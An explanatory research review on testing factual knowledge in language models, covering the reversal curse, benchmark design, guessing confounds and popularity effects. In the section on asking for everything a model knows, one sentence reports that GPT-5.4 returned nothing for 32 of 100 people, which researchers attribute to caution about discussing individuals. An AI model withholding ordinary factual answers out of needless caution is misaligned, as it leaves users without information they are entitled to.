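In WikiProfile, the direction of a question depends on the order in which the article mentions the two entities. A direct question asks for the second entity and a reverse question asks for the first. One of its facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The article names Love and Money first, so the reverse question gives Paterson's name and asks for the band. If a graph stored this fact as (Bobby Paterson, member of, Love and Money), WikiProfile's reverse question would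 be a forward question about the triple.

| Questions about the fact | What the model sees | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two encoding tasks | the article up to Paterson's name, either to continue or with a question at the end | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | the names of both bands, in formal or everyday wording | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | Paterson's name and Friends Again, in formal or everyday wording | Love and Money |
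| Four multiple-choice questions | each direct and reverse question with four options | a letter |

Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect),

which leaves out replies that are only partly right or don't answer the question. A fact counts as encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks, without thinking. It counts as known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions. The first standard is deliberately easy and the second strict, because the researchers wanted to separate facts that a model has stored from facts it can reliably produce.

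Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions. It answered each open question using Google Search, and the researchers discarded the fact if the model found several answers or the question needed clarification. Reverse questions caused most of the losses, and the steps involving them removed about 44% of the facts that already had a usable direct question. For example, the fact that Cumulus Media owns the radio station WWWQ is rejected under the instructions because the company owns many stations. WikiProfile therefore can't show how models handle a question with many correct answers, such as "Who was born in Florence?"

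Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to have only one answer, such as the director of a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. These details can help a model guess, so the true gap between the directions may be larger than the measured one.

### The gap between the directions

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts but knew far fewer of them.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
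| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

Part of the shortfall comes from reverse questions. Without thinking, 12 of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones about facts they had encoded. GPT-5 scored 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. With thinking, it gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, so the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

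Restricting the analysis to encoded facts could favour direct questions, because both encoding tasks ask for the same entity as the direct question. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts and still found the gap. They also found it when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. The choice between everyday and formal wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

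The published figures also show roughly how often GPT-5 recalled a fact in only one direction. About 65% of its encoded facts were known, or recalled in both directions. The rest of this table follows from that figure and the two separate scores.

| Encoded facts, GPT-5 without thinking | Recalled in reverse | Not recalled in reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled directly | 65% | 18% |
| Not recalled directly | 9% | 8% |

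The 9% is surprising if reverse questions are just a harder way to reach the same stored fact, since a model that can answer the harder question should also be able to answer the easier one. GPT-5 answered the direct question for about 87% of the facts it recalled in reverse and about 70% of those it didn't, so success in one direction only modestly predicted success in the other. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' suggestion that models store the two directions separately, although their evidence came from much smaller experiments. Some of the 9% may also be facts whose reverse question contained a helpful extra detail.

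### What multiple choice can show

When given four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They argue that if the link from Paterson to his band were missing, the models should struggle in any question format.

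That doesn't follow if the format lets a model answer without the link, which could happen in at least two ways. One is elimination. The options in the reverse question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. But the question describes the new band as including former members of Friends Again, so a careful reader can reject that option without knowing anything about music. In the direct version, two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, are also former members of Friends Again, but the question doesn't mention this. Here the reverse question is easier for a reason unrelated to direction. To find out how common this is, a tester could delete Paterson's name from the question and see how often models still choose the right band.

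The other way is to use the direct link on each option, as a model can with a yes/no question that names both entities. For a tail t and four possible heads h₁ to h₄, Bayes' rule gives

p(hᵢ | t) = p(t | hᵢ) p(hᵢ) / Σⱼ p(t | hⱼ) p(hⱼ).

If the four options are equally likely beforehand, only the probabilities p(t | hᵢ) matter, and a model uses these same probabilities to get from a band to its bassist. Suppose a model gives Paterson a 30% probability of being the bassist of Love and Money and 0.1% for each of the other three bands. It can then choose the right band with probability 0.3 / 0.303, or about 99%, without any stored link from Paterson to the band. In an open question, the sum runs over every band the model has learned about, and the prompt doesn't indicate which ones to consider.

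The multiple-choice results show that the models have stored some connection between the two names, but not that it works from the second name to the first. Researchers could test this by teaching a model invented facts in one order only, confirming that it fails open questions in the reverse order, and then asking the same questions with answer options. If it chose correctly, a link from the first name to the second would be enough to explain the multiple-choice results.

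### How thinking might close the gap

Thinking might help a model in a similar way. A model asked which band Paterson formed could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and check who played bass in each. Alternatively, thinking might help it retrieve a stored link from Paterson to the band.

Calderon and colleagues favour the retrieval explanation. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. But both explanations predict this result, because a fact counts as encoded if the model can get from the band to the bassist, and the model needs that same ability to check a list of bands.

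They also considered whether thinking merely makes replies more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. This explanation doesn't fit the models trained to think, which became more consistent. It fits the Gemma 3 models better. These were only instructed to reason step by step, and with that instruction they more often gave at least one right answer but less often gave it reliably.

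*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) gives better evidence that thinking can work without a stored reverse link. It uses the dataset of invented people from the original reversal-curse experiments. Models given only ordinary fine-tuning failed completely on the reverse questions, even with many attempts. Models that were also trained to think, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful attempts, got some of them right. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. The original dataset has only 90 people, so a model could plausibly search through their names, which would be much harder with every band in the world.

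What models write while thinking also suggests that they sometimes search. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning about simple factual questions rarely had several logical steps. It tended to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers put the facts it had recalled into the prompt, without the statement that gave the answer.

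Reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when the text contains no search for the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the repeated sentence and 27.9% with normal thinking. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from templates, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Extra computation therefore seems to account for most of the improvement when the model answers once. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had up to 100 attempts and needed only one right answer.

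Recalling related facts can lead a model to a wrong answer when those facts are false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of replies were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers still found a smaller difference when they compared replies to the same question. A model that checked each candidate band against a false memory of its members could reject the right answer.

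None of these experiments on real facts compares reasoning on direct and reverse questions, so it remains unclear how GPT-5 closed most of its gap. Searching through candidate answers should help most when there are few of them, so the search explanation would be weaker if thinking helped as much with "Which person?" as with "Which country?".

Even the remaining 2 points may not be a fixed limit. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models by default don't reason as well as they could on recall questions, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

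### Obscure answers and obscure cues

An obscure name can cause trouble both as the answer and as the cue, the name given in the question. Bayes' rule shows the effect on answers. For a head h and a tail t, it can be written as

p(h | t) / p(h) = p(t | h) / p(t).

Reading one name therefore makes the other more likely by the same factor in both directions. Suppose that a model's probability for "Tom Cruise" is 1% before it reads any cue, and its probability for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is 0.01%. If the link between them multiplies each probability by 50, then

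p(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer) = 50 × 1% = 50%

p(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise) = 50 × 0.01% = 0.5%.

The link is equally strong in both directions, but the model would name the famous son half the time and the obscure mother almost never. This reasoning applies to a loose association between two names. If the model had fully learned who Cruise's mother is, her obscurity wouldn't matter, because the question would have only one possible answer.

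GPT-4 named obscure parents far more often than it named their famous children, so the obscurity of the answers can't explain the gap and may even have reduced it. The obscurity of the names in the questions is a more likely explanation. If "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rarely appears in a model's training text, the model has few chances to learn what should follow that name, whereas many texts about Tom Cruise go on to mention his family.

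*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of popularity directly, using symmetric relations from Wikidata. For example, the researchers asked whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then asked the same question with the names exchanged. Their main model was OLMo 2 32B, whose developers publish its training data, so they could count how often each name appeared in it. They called an entity frequent if its names appeared at least 100,000 times. The table gives the share of marriages that the model recognised, where the rare spouse appeared no more than about 1,000 times.

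| First and second name in the triple | Names in the triple's order | Names swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, rare | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Rare, frequent | 42.1% | 66.4% |
| Frequent, frequent | 66.6% | 67.3% |

The model did better when the frequent name came first, and the difference disappeared when both names were frequent. The same pattern held for siblings and twin towns, but for countries and regions that share a border there was little or no difference at the rarest level. The researchers suggest that well-known entities usually come first in ordinary sentences, so the model has seen more text in that order.

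These were yes/no questions, so recognition can depend on the order of the names. WikiProfile may not have shown this because its facts come from Wikipedia's opening paragraphs and may involve fewer very rare names. But the marriage statements were all true, so a model that was just more likely to say "yes" after a famous name would produce the same table. Testing false marriages with the same mix of famous and obscure names would show whether the model was recognising facts or just agreeing.

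In WikiProfile, popularity made more difference than direction. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 63.3% from the least-visited fifth. However, page visits measure interest in the article, not in each of the two entities. In a reverse question, the answer is often the article's subject, while the cue may be someone the article mentions once. Obscure cues could therefore explain some of GPT-5's 9-point gap.

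### Designing a fair comparison

To measure the effect of direction alone, a tester has to keep everything else as similar as possible:

- Both entities should be about equally well known. If that isn't possible, the test needs as many facts with a famous head and an obscure tail as the other way round.
- Both questions should have the same number of right answers, or the tester should ask for the full list each time.
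- The answers should be of the same type and come from similar numbers of candidates.
- The two wordings should be equally natural and give equally strong hints, with several versions of each.

The inverse question must also follow from the original fact, as Jeon and colleagues require.

The marriage figures show why the balance matters. Using only the first row of the table would give a gap of 26 points between the order in the triple and the swapped order. Averaging the first two rows gives 56.5% and 55.7%, so the apparent effect of direction almost vanishes, as one would expect for a symmetric relation, where the order in the triple is arbitrary. Grouping the results by popularity instead gives averages of about 69% when the frequent name comes first and 44% when the rare one does. With a relation such as "mother", a gap between the two directions that remained after averaging over popularity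 would be better evidence of an effect of direction.

Adding famous parents with obscure children could balance the celebrity test, in which Berglund and colleagues used famous children with mostly obscure parents. If models did badly in both groups when the question named the obscure person, popularity would be the likelier cause. If they did badly whenever the question asked for the child, the likelier cause would be the relation or its wording. Birthplaces are harder to balance because the place is usually much better known than the person.

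Each fact should also serve as its own control. He and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the facts that a model gets right or wrong in both directions and compares the other two groups:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

where a is the number of facts the model gets right only in the first direction and b the number it gets right only in the second. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 had encoded roughly 2,000 facts. The estimates above imply that it recalled about 370 of them only directly and 190 only in reverse. This gives χ² ≈ 58, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The 9-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the test can't tell whether its cause is direction, popularity or the extra details in the questions.

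No published study appears to have used all these controls in one comparison, or to have repeated WikiProfile or the celebrity test on models released in late 2026. Such a study should also report results with and without thinking, since that choice alone changed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

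## What right and wrong answers show about knowledge

Even a comparison with all these controls records only which replies match the answer key. Suppose a tester asks for the native language of the actor Jean Marais and a model replies "French". To conclude that the model knows the triple (Jean Marais, native language, French), the tester must assume that a model without this fact would probably have answered differently. If the model replies "Italian", the tester must assume that a model with the fact would have answered "French" to conclude that this one doesn't know it.

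Two probabilities express these assumptions. Let k be the chance that a model answers correctly if it knows the fact, and g the chance that it answers correctly if it doesn't. If knowing and not knowing are equally likely beforehand,

P(knows | right answer) = k / (k + g)

P(doesn't know | wrong answer) = (1 − g) / ((1 − g) + (1 − k)).

A model that knows a fact answers correctly with probability k, and a model that doesn't know it answers correctly with probability g. If the model is equally likely to know the fact or not before the test, then with k = 95% and g = 2%, a right answer makes it 98% likely that the model knows the fact. If the answer is so easy to guess that g = 50%, that probability falls to 66%. If clumsy wording lowers k to 60% while g stays at 2%, a wrong answer makes it only 71% likely that the model doesn't know the fact.

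### Right answers without the fact

A model can score well by giving the answers that are common for a relation, whatever the head. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* with a second version of LAMA's Wikidata questions, in which every answer within a relation occurred equally often. BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new set. Its five most common answers for each relation made up 58% of its replies on LAMA and still made up 52% on the new set, even though the five most common correct answers there covered only 8% of the questions.

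Cao and colleagues also hid the head, so that BERT was given only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, its answers with and without the head correlated above 0.6. They conclude that BERT was mostly guessing, with some guidance from the head. That guidance still helped, since always giving the most common answer would have scored about 1.7% on the new set. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the new facts were harder.

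Names give further clues. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT gave the right native language for Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered "Italian". They made a harder version of LAMA, called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), with two filters:

- The first removes a triple if the head's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers.
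- The second asks BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in. If the right answer is among BERT's first three guesses, the triple goes. This removed 58% of the triples about native languages.

BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% with the first filter and to 20.2% with both. The filters remove questions where a right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. They can't show that BERT lacked the facts in those questions, because a model can know that Jean Marais spoke French and also be able to guess it. The second filter depends on BERT's own associations, so a tester would have to run it again for another model.

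Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use a more direct control. They fill the templates with invented people, whose birthplaces no model can have memorised. If a model still gives a confident answer, it must be relying on the name or the wording. They accept an answer as exact recall only if it meets four conditions:

- It is correct.
- It is among the model's top three for at least five wordings.
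- Neither the name nor the wording gives it away.
- The fact is popular enough that the model has probably memorised it.

They then examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how models store facts. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had completed all of them correctly. It had probably relied on clues for 510 of them, and 365 were probably too obscure for it to have memorised. The two groups may overlap. The popularity rule is also only a proxy for memorisation, since a model can memorise an obscure fact.

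In a multiple-choice test, the options add a third source of luck. If a model knows a share s of the facts and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s) / n,

and a tester can solve this for s. The correction works only for blind guesses. Oji and colleagues tested an English model on 500 facts with five options each. It scored 68.8% when they drew the wrong options at random from the same relation and 55.2% when they chose similar ones. The formula turns these scores into 61% and 44%, although the facts were the same.

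They also measured guessing directly by giving the Persian version of the test to the English model, which had no Persian training. It scored 31.4% with random wrong options and 26.0% with similar ones, while blind guessing would give 20%. A tester who took 20% as the baseline would credit this model with knowledge it probably doesn't have.

*BenchMarker* (2026) proposes a check for questions whose options give away the answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. If most of them choose correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question, the item has a shortcut. Checking the guess matters for questions made from triples, because a model shown "Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice" may work out that the question asks for the capital of France, and it then needs the fact to choose Paris.

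### Wrong answers despite the fact

A small change in a prompt's wording can turn wrong answers into right ones. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) changed a template about athletes from "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position", and accuracy on that relation rose by 23.2 points. They raised BERT-base's average accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata triples from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts and combining them.

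Such gains don't always mean that the new wording helped the model recall facts. Cao and colleagues found that the best prompts tended to have default answers that matched those in the test. On questions about where people had worked, "used to work in ___" scored 11.0% and "was born in ___" scored 40.3%, even though the second describes a different relation. A tester can measure how much of a gain comes from better defaults by trying both wordings with the head hidden.

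Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of Uganda is ___" with a sentence about where the government has its seat. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80%, while that of the Llama 2 models did not drop. A few countries have their government outside the capital, but far too few to explain BERT's result.

A question can also be ambiguous. Given "Rodmarton is a", BERT-large continued with "farmer" or "businessman", although Rodmarton is a village in England. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, put an example in front of the question to show what kind of answer they wanted.

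| Example before the question | BERT-large's first answer | Probability of "village" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | farmer | below 2.5% |
| an airport, described as an airport | town | 14.7% |
| Nantmor, described as a village | village | 75.5% |

They take the second row as proof that BERT knew what Rodmarton was. The row does show that the first answer came partly from a misunderstanding, but BERT may have guessed the second answer from the name, since many English place names end in "-ton". The third row is weaker evidence because the example contains the answer. A fair check uses examples with other answers and repeats the question with an invented name such as "Rodmerton".

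Sometimes the model gives the right answer in a form that doesn't match the answer key. LAMA's template for religion, "is affiliated with the ___ religion", calls for "Christian", but the key has "Christianity". Adolphs and colleagues noticed this when they investigated why examples helped so much with that relation. Jiang and colleagues had gained 60 points on it by using "who converted to ___", which calls for a noun. Listing the most frequent rejected replies for each relation would reveal such mismatches in minutes.

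The triple itself may be out of date. Adolphs and colleagues illustrate their method with (Tiger Woods, age, 45), which was true when they wrote but became false at the end of 2021. A question about his date of birth would have kept the same answer. If the triple was never true, for example because an editor entered the wrong birthplace, rewording the question won't help, and the tester needs a second source.

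The rate of such errors depends on where the triples come from. For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski had one language model extract triples from Wikipedia and another check them against passages from Wikipedia and the web. The second model found support for 91.5% of the triples. The share of bad triples is lower than the remaining 8.5%, because the checking model also makes mistakes. In a sample of 100 checks, it agreed with people 84% of the time.

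Finally, a model may be able to complete an answer that it fails to start. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They excluded one-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three English question sets not made from triples, while a random first token lowered accuracy. They graded the replies with a language model, which agreed with human-checked labels on 93% of a sample and mostly erred by rejecting correct replies.

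A corrected error doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, because the cue gives away part of the answer. Given "Flor" as the first token of a birthplace, a model that knows nothing about Dante could still complete it as "Florence". The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third of those where the right token had ranked below 1,000th.

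Sok and colleagues have two better arguments that the models knew the answers. First, when models reasoned before answering, they also solved most of the questions that the cue had helped them get right. Second, models continued the start of a right answer more confidently than the start of a wrong answer of the same type that had seemed equally likely beforehand. But the models seldom found the right start without help, so whether they knew the answers depends on what counts as knowing.

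### Definitions of knowing

Under the simplest definition, a model knows a fact if it answers one prompt about it correctly. Petroni et al. and Jiang et al. regard scores based on this definition as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a different prompt might have produced the right answer for some of the facts it missed. Jiang et al. also counted a fact as known if any of their prompts for the relation succeeded, which raised BERT-base's score to as much as 52.6%.

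But a score is a lower bound only if right answers can't be guesses, and more prompts give a model more chances to guess. If a model that didn't know a fact had a 2% chance of guessing it on each of 40 independent prompts, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Answers to real prompts for the same relation are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but the 52.6% may still include many lucky guesses.

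Requiring correct answers across paraphrases removes most lucky hits, but it can also count real knowledge as missing. Dong, Xu and colleagues give an example in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*. Alpaca, a small open model, completed "William Shakespeare's job is" with "a playwright", but answered "a boatman" when the prompt used his nickname "Swan of Avon". If knowledge requires both answers to be right, Alpaca doesn't know that Shakespeare was a playwright. A more natural explanation is that it doesn't know the nickname, which is a separate fact.

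Dong and colleagues propose a measure called KaRR, the knowledge assessment risk ratio. It compares the probability of the right answer with what it would be if the prompt left out the relation or the head. For a triple (h, r, t),

relation ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t | h)

head ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t | r)

KaRR = √(relation ratio × head ratio).

Each probability is an average over different names and wordings. Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 55% after Shakespeare's usual name and 5% after the nickname. If both names count equally, p(t | h, r) is 30%. If "playwright" has a 1% chance after sentences about Shakespeare in general and a 0.5% chance after sentences about other people's jobs, the two ratios are 30 and 60, and KaRR is about 42. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known when KaRR is above 22, so they would count this one as known even though the model rarely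 gives "playwright" after the nickname.

They chose the threshold of 22 so that the share of facts GPT-2 XL "knew" would match human judgement on a sample of 200 facts, and it may not suit other models. The head ratio also penalises common answers. If a model gives "actor" a 25% chance for people in general, the head ratio for any actor can't exceed 1 / 0.25 = 4. The relation ratio would then have to be at least 22² / 4 = 121 for the combined score to reach 22. A model could therefore be certain that someone was an actor and still score below 22.

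Dong and colleagues tested the penalty with false facts, which they made by replacing right answers with wrong ones that GPT-2 XL tends to give for the relation. KaRR accepted 1.9% of these false facts and about 17% of the true ones. A rule that counts a fact as known whenever the answer is among the model's top ten accepted 64% of the false facts and 17% of the true ones. The test puts the top-ten rule at a disadvantage, because the false answers came from the model's top five when the prompt had no head. For individual facts, KaRR also agreed better with human ratings than the older methods did. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for a method that measures consistency across paraphrases. KaRR requires access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

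All these definitions concern forward questions. Under a definition that requires both directions, such as WikiProfile's, the model would also have to answer "Shakespeare" when asked for a playwright. The table gives the verdicts for a model with the probabilities above, assuming that it answers "playwright" after the usual name and "boatman" after the nickname.

| Definition | Result | Does it know the fact? |
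| --- | --- | --- |
| One successful prompt | right with the usual name | yes |
| Success across names and wordings | wrong with the nickname | no |
| KaRR above 22 | about 42 | yes |
| Success in both directions, usual name | right, and probably names Shakespeare as a playwright | probably yes |

The last verdict depends largely on Shakespeare's fame. A model that knows equally well that Thomas Kyd was a playwright would fail the test for that fact, because it would name Shakespeare again. The definition works only for facts with one right answer in each direction, or when the tester asks for complete lists.

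These verdicts are compatible because the definitions serve different purposes. The first can be used to find out whether a fact left any trace in the model. The second is closer to what matters to someone who wants to rely on the model's answers, provided that the questions are worded as people would ask them.

### What a percentage depends on

An overall score on thousands of triples depends on how many questions come from each source. Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on questions from four sources and, for each source, averaged its F1 scores over the same question types. It scored 74.0% on general facts from Wikidata, 62.7% on biology and 49.0% on medicine. On Google-RE, which covers births and deaths, it scored 35.8%, probably because questions about dates and places have so many possible answers.

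The choice of triples within a relation also affects scores. In LAMA's questions about continents, the answer is "Antarctica" 72% of the time, because Wikidata has entries for many small Antarctic islands. Jiang and colleagues reduced the effect by calculating accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaging. BERT-base's score fell from 31.1% to 22.8%, and the score from always giving the most common answer fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. Wiland and colleagues instead selected the triples for BEAR so that each answer in a relation occurs equally often.

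An entity's popularity also has a large effect. PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues made from Wikidata triples, measures popularity by the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page. Saynova and colleagues cite Mallen and colleagues' finding that popularity correlates strongly with what models have memorised. Head-to-Tail, a similar set, divides entities into popular, middling and obscure groups. The "head" in its name means the popular end of the range, not the head of a triple.

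Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about famous entities and 20% of those about obscure ones. It scores 74% on a test where nine in ten questions are about famous entities, and 26% if the proportions are reversed. More questions in the same proportions would make each score more precise but would not bring the two closer together. BEAR's standard version leaves out entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 visits between 2016 and 2023, so its scores provide little evidence about knowledge of obscure facts.

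Popularity is less useful for predicting which wrong answer a model will give. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests with 2,925 questions, each with two scientists as candidates. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, although one might expect fame to attract wrong answers. One Claude model's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Perhaps models know enough about famous scientists to rule them out.

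A score also depends on whether the graph, or the test itself, was in the training data. Learning a fact from Wikipedia is legitimate, but a test can favour models that were trained on the test's own source. Wiland and colleagues suspect that LAMA favours models like BERT, which were trained heavily on Wikipedia. On the relations that LAMA and BEAR share, BERT's lead over models like GPT-2 was smaller on BEAR.

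Training on the graph could also distort a comparison of forward and inverse questions. The models that He, Wang and Wang trained on Wikidata triples hardly improved on the inverse questions. A copy of Wikidata in a model's training data could widen the gap between the two directions in the same way, and the gap would then partly reflect how the graph stores its facts. If a model repeated errors found only in the graph, that would be one sign of such training.

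Removing a fact from the training data is difficult. Oji and colleagues removed facts from Persian text in different ways, continued training their English model on that text, and then tested it in Persian with similar wrong options.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
| --- | --- |
| complete | 46.6% |
| without sentences that name both the head and the tail | 40.0% |
| without any sentence that names the head | 32.4% |
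| without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The last row shows that the drop in the third row came from losing the facts, not from having less text. Deleting only the sentences that named both entities left much of the information in place, probably because neighbouring sentences also conveyed it. A contamination check that searches the training data for sentences naming both entities would therefore miss many of the places where a model could have learned the fact.

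### What triples leave out

A language model that correctly answered questions about every triple in Wikidata would still have shown only some kinds of knowledge. A triple can record that the *Titanic* sank after hitting an iceberg, but not why the damage was enough to sink it. Procedures are also hard to put into triples. A recipe's ingredients fit, as in (bread, has ingredient, yeast), but the order of the steps and the way the dough should feel don't.

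Triples tend to leave out degrees and conditions. (Influenza, symptom, fever) doesn't show how common fever is. (Water, boiling point, 100 °C) is true only at normal air pressure, so a model that answers "it depends on the altitude" may show more knowledge than the expected answer requires. Wikidata can attach the pressure to such a statement, just as it can attach a date, but a question template with slots for only the head and the tail leaves it out.

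A graph can represent some of this by creating an extra entity, such as a particular measurement, and linking it to both the temperature and the pressure. The question then requires several triples, so a wrong answer no longer shows which one the model lacked. Dong and colleagues list the restriction to single triples as a limitation of their tests, as do Luo and colleagues. Wiland and colleagues add that BEAR doesn't test common sense, such as how physical objects behave.

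A model may also know individual facts without being able to use them together. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also asked about each scientist separately, to distinguish errors by models that had answered both single questions correctly from errors by models that had got both wrong. A test made only of single triples would miss the first kind of error.

### Asking for everything a model knows

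Giordano and Razniewski object that fixed questions measure only what the tester thought to ask. In *Beyond Questions*, they propose giving a model an entity's name and asking for every fact it knows about that entity, as triples. Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 entities, which they drew at random from Wikipedia and then filtered for clarity and content. For each entity, it has the Wikipedia article and about 15 web documents, from which a language model extracted an average of 110 reference triples.

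They tested 20 models on 500 of the entities. A model's triple counted towards precision if the documents supported it, and a reference triple counted towards recall if it followed from what the model wrote.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 16.2% |

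No model combined high precision with high recall, and none passed 35% recall. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that omissions limit models more than false statements do.

The method can reveal things that a list of questions would miss, such as whether a model produces facts about entities that don't exist. The researchers also asked about 100 such entities, including the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 produced facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A test made from a graph's triples wouldn't include these entities, because the graph has no facts about them.

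But low recall is poor evidence of ignorance. The prompt allows for lists of only five or ten facts on less popular subjects, and a list that short can't cover most of 110 reference triples. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for more facts, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, while its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting, but for only 15 at its highest. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers attribute to caution about discussing individuals.

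Scoring is also less certain than with a short answer key. The model that judged whether one set of facts supported another agreed with people 80% of the time. Missing documents can also lower precision. A search for up to 20 web pages finds only about 41% of the information that a search for 200 finds, so a true but obscure statement may count as unsupported.

Fixed questions are better for comparing models because they test every model on the same facts. GPT-5 Nano's 92.8% precision, by contrast, applies only to the few facts it generated. Fixed questions also let a tester reword a question without changing the fact being tested.

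Comparing a model's answers in the two directions also requires fixed questions. The BeQu prompt names an entity and asks for triples that start from it. A model given "Irène Joliot-Curie" may list Marie Curie as her mother, but this doesn't show that it could name Irène as Marie's daughter. The tester could run the prompt again with Marie Curie's name, but if the new list omitted Irène, the tester would still have to ask who Marie Curie's children were.
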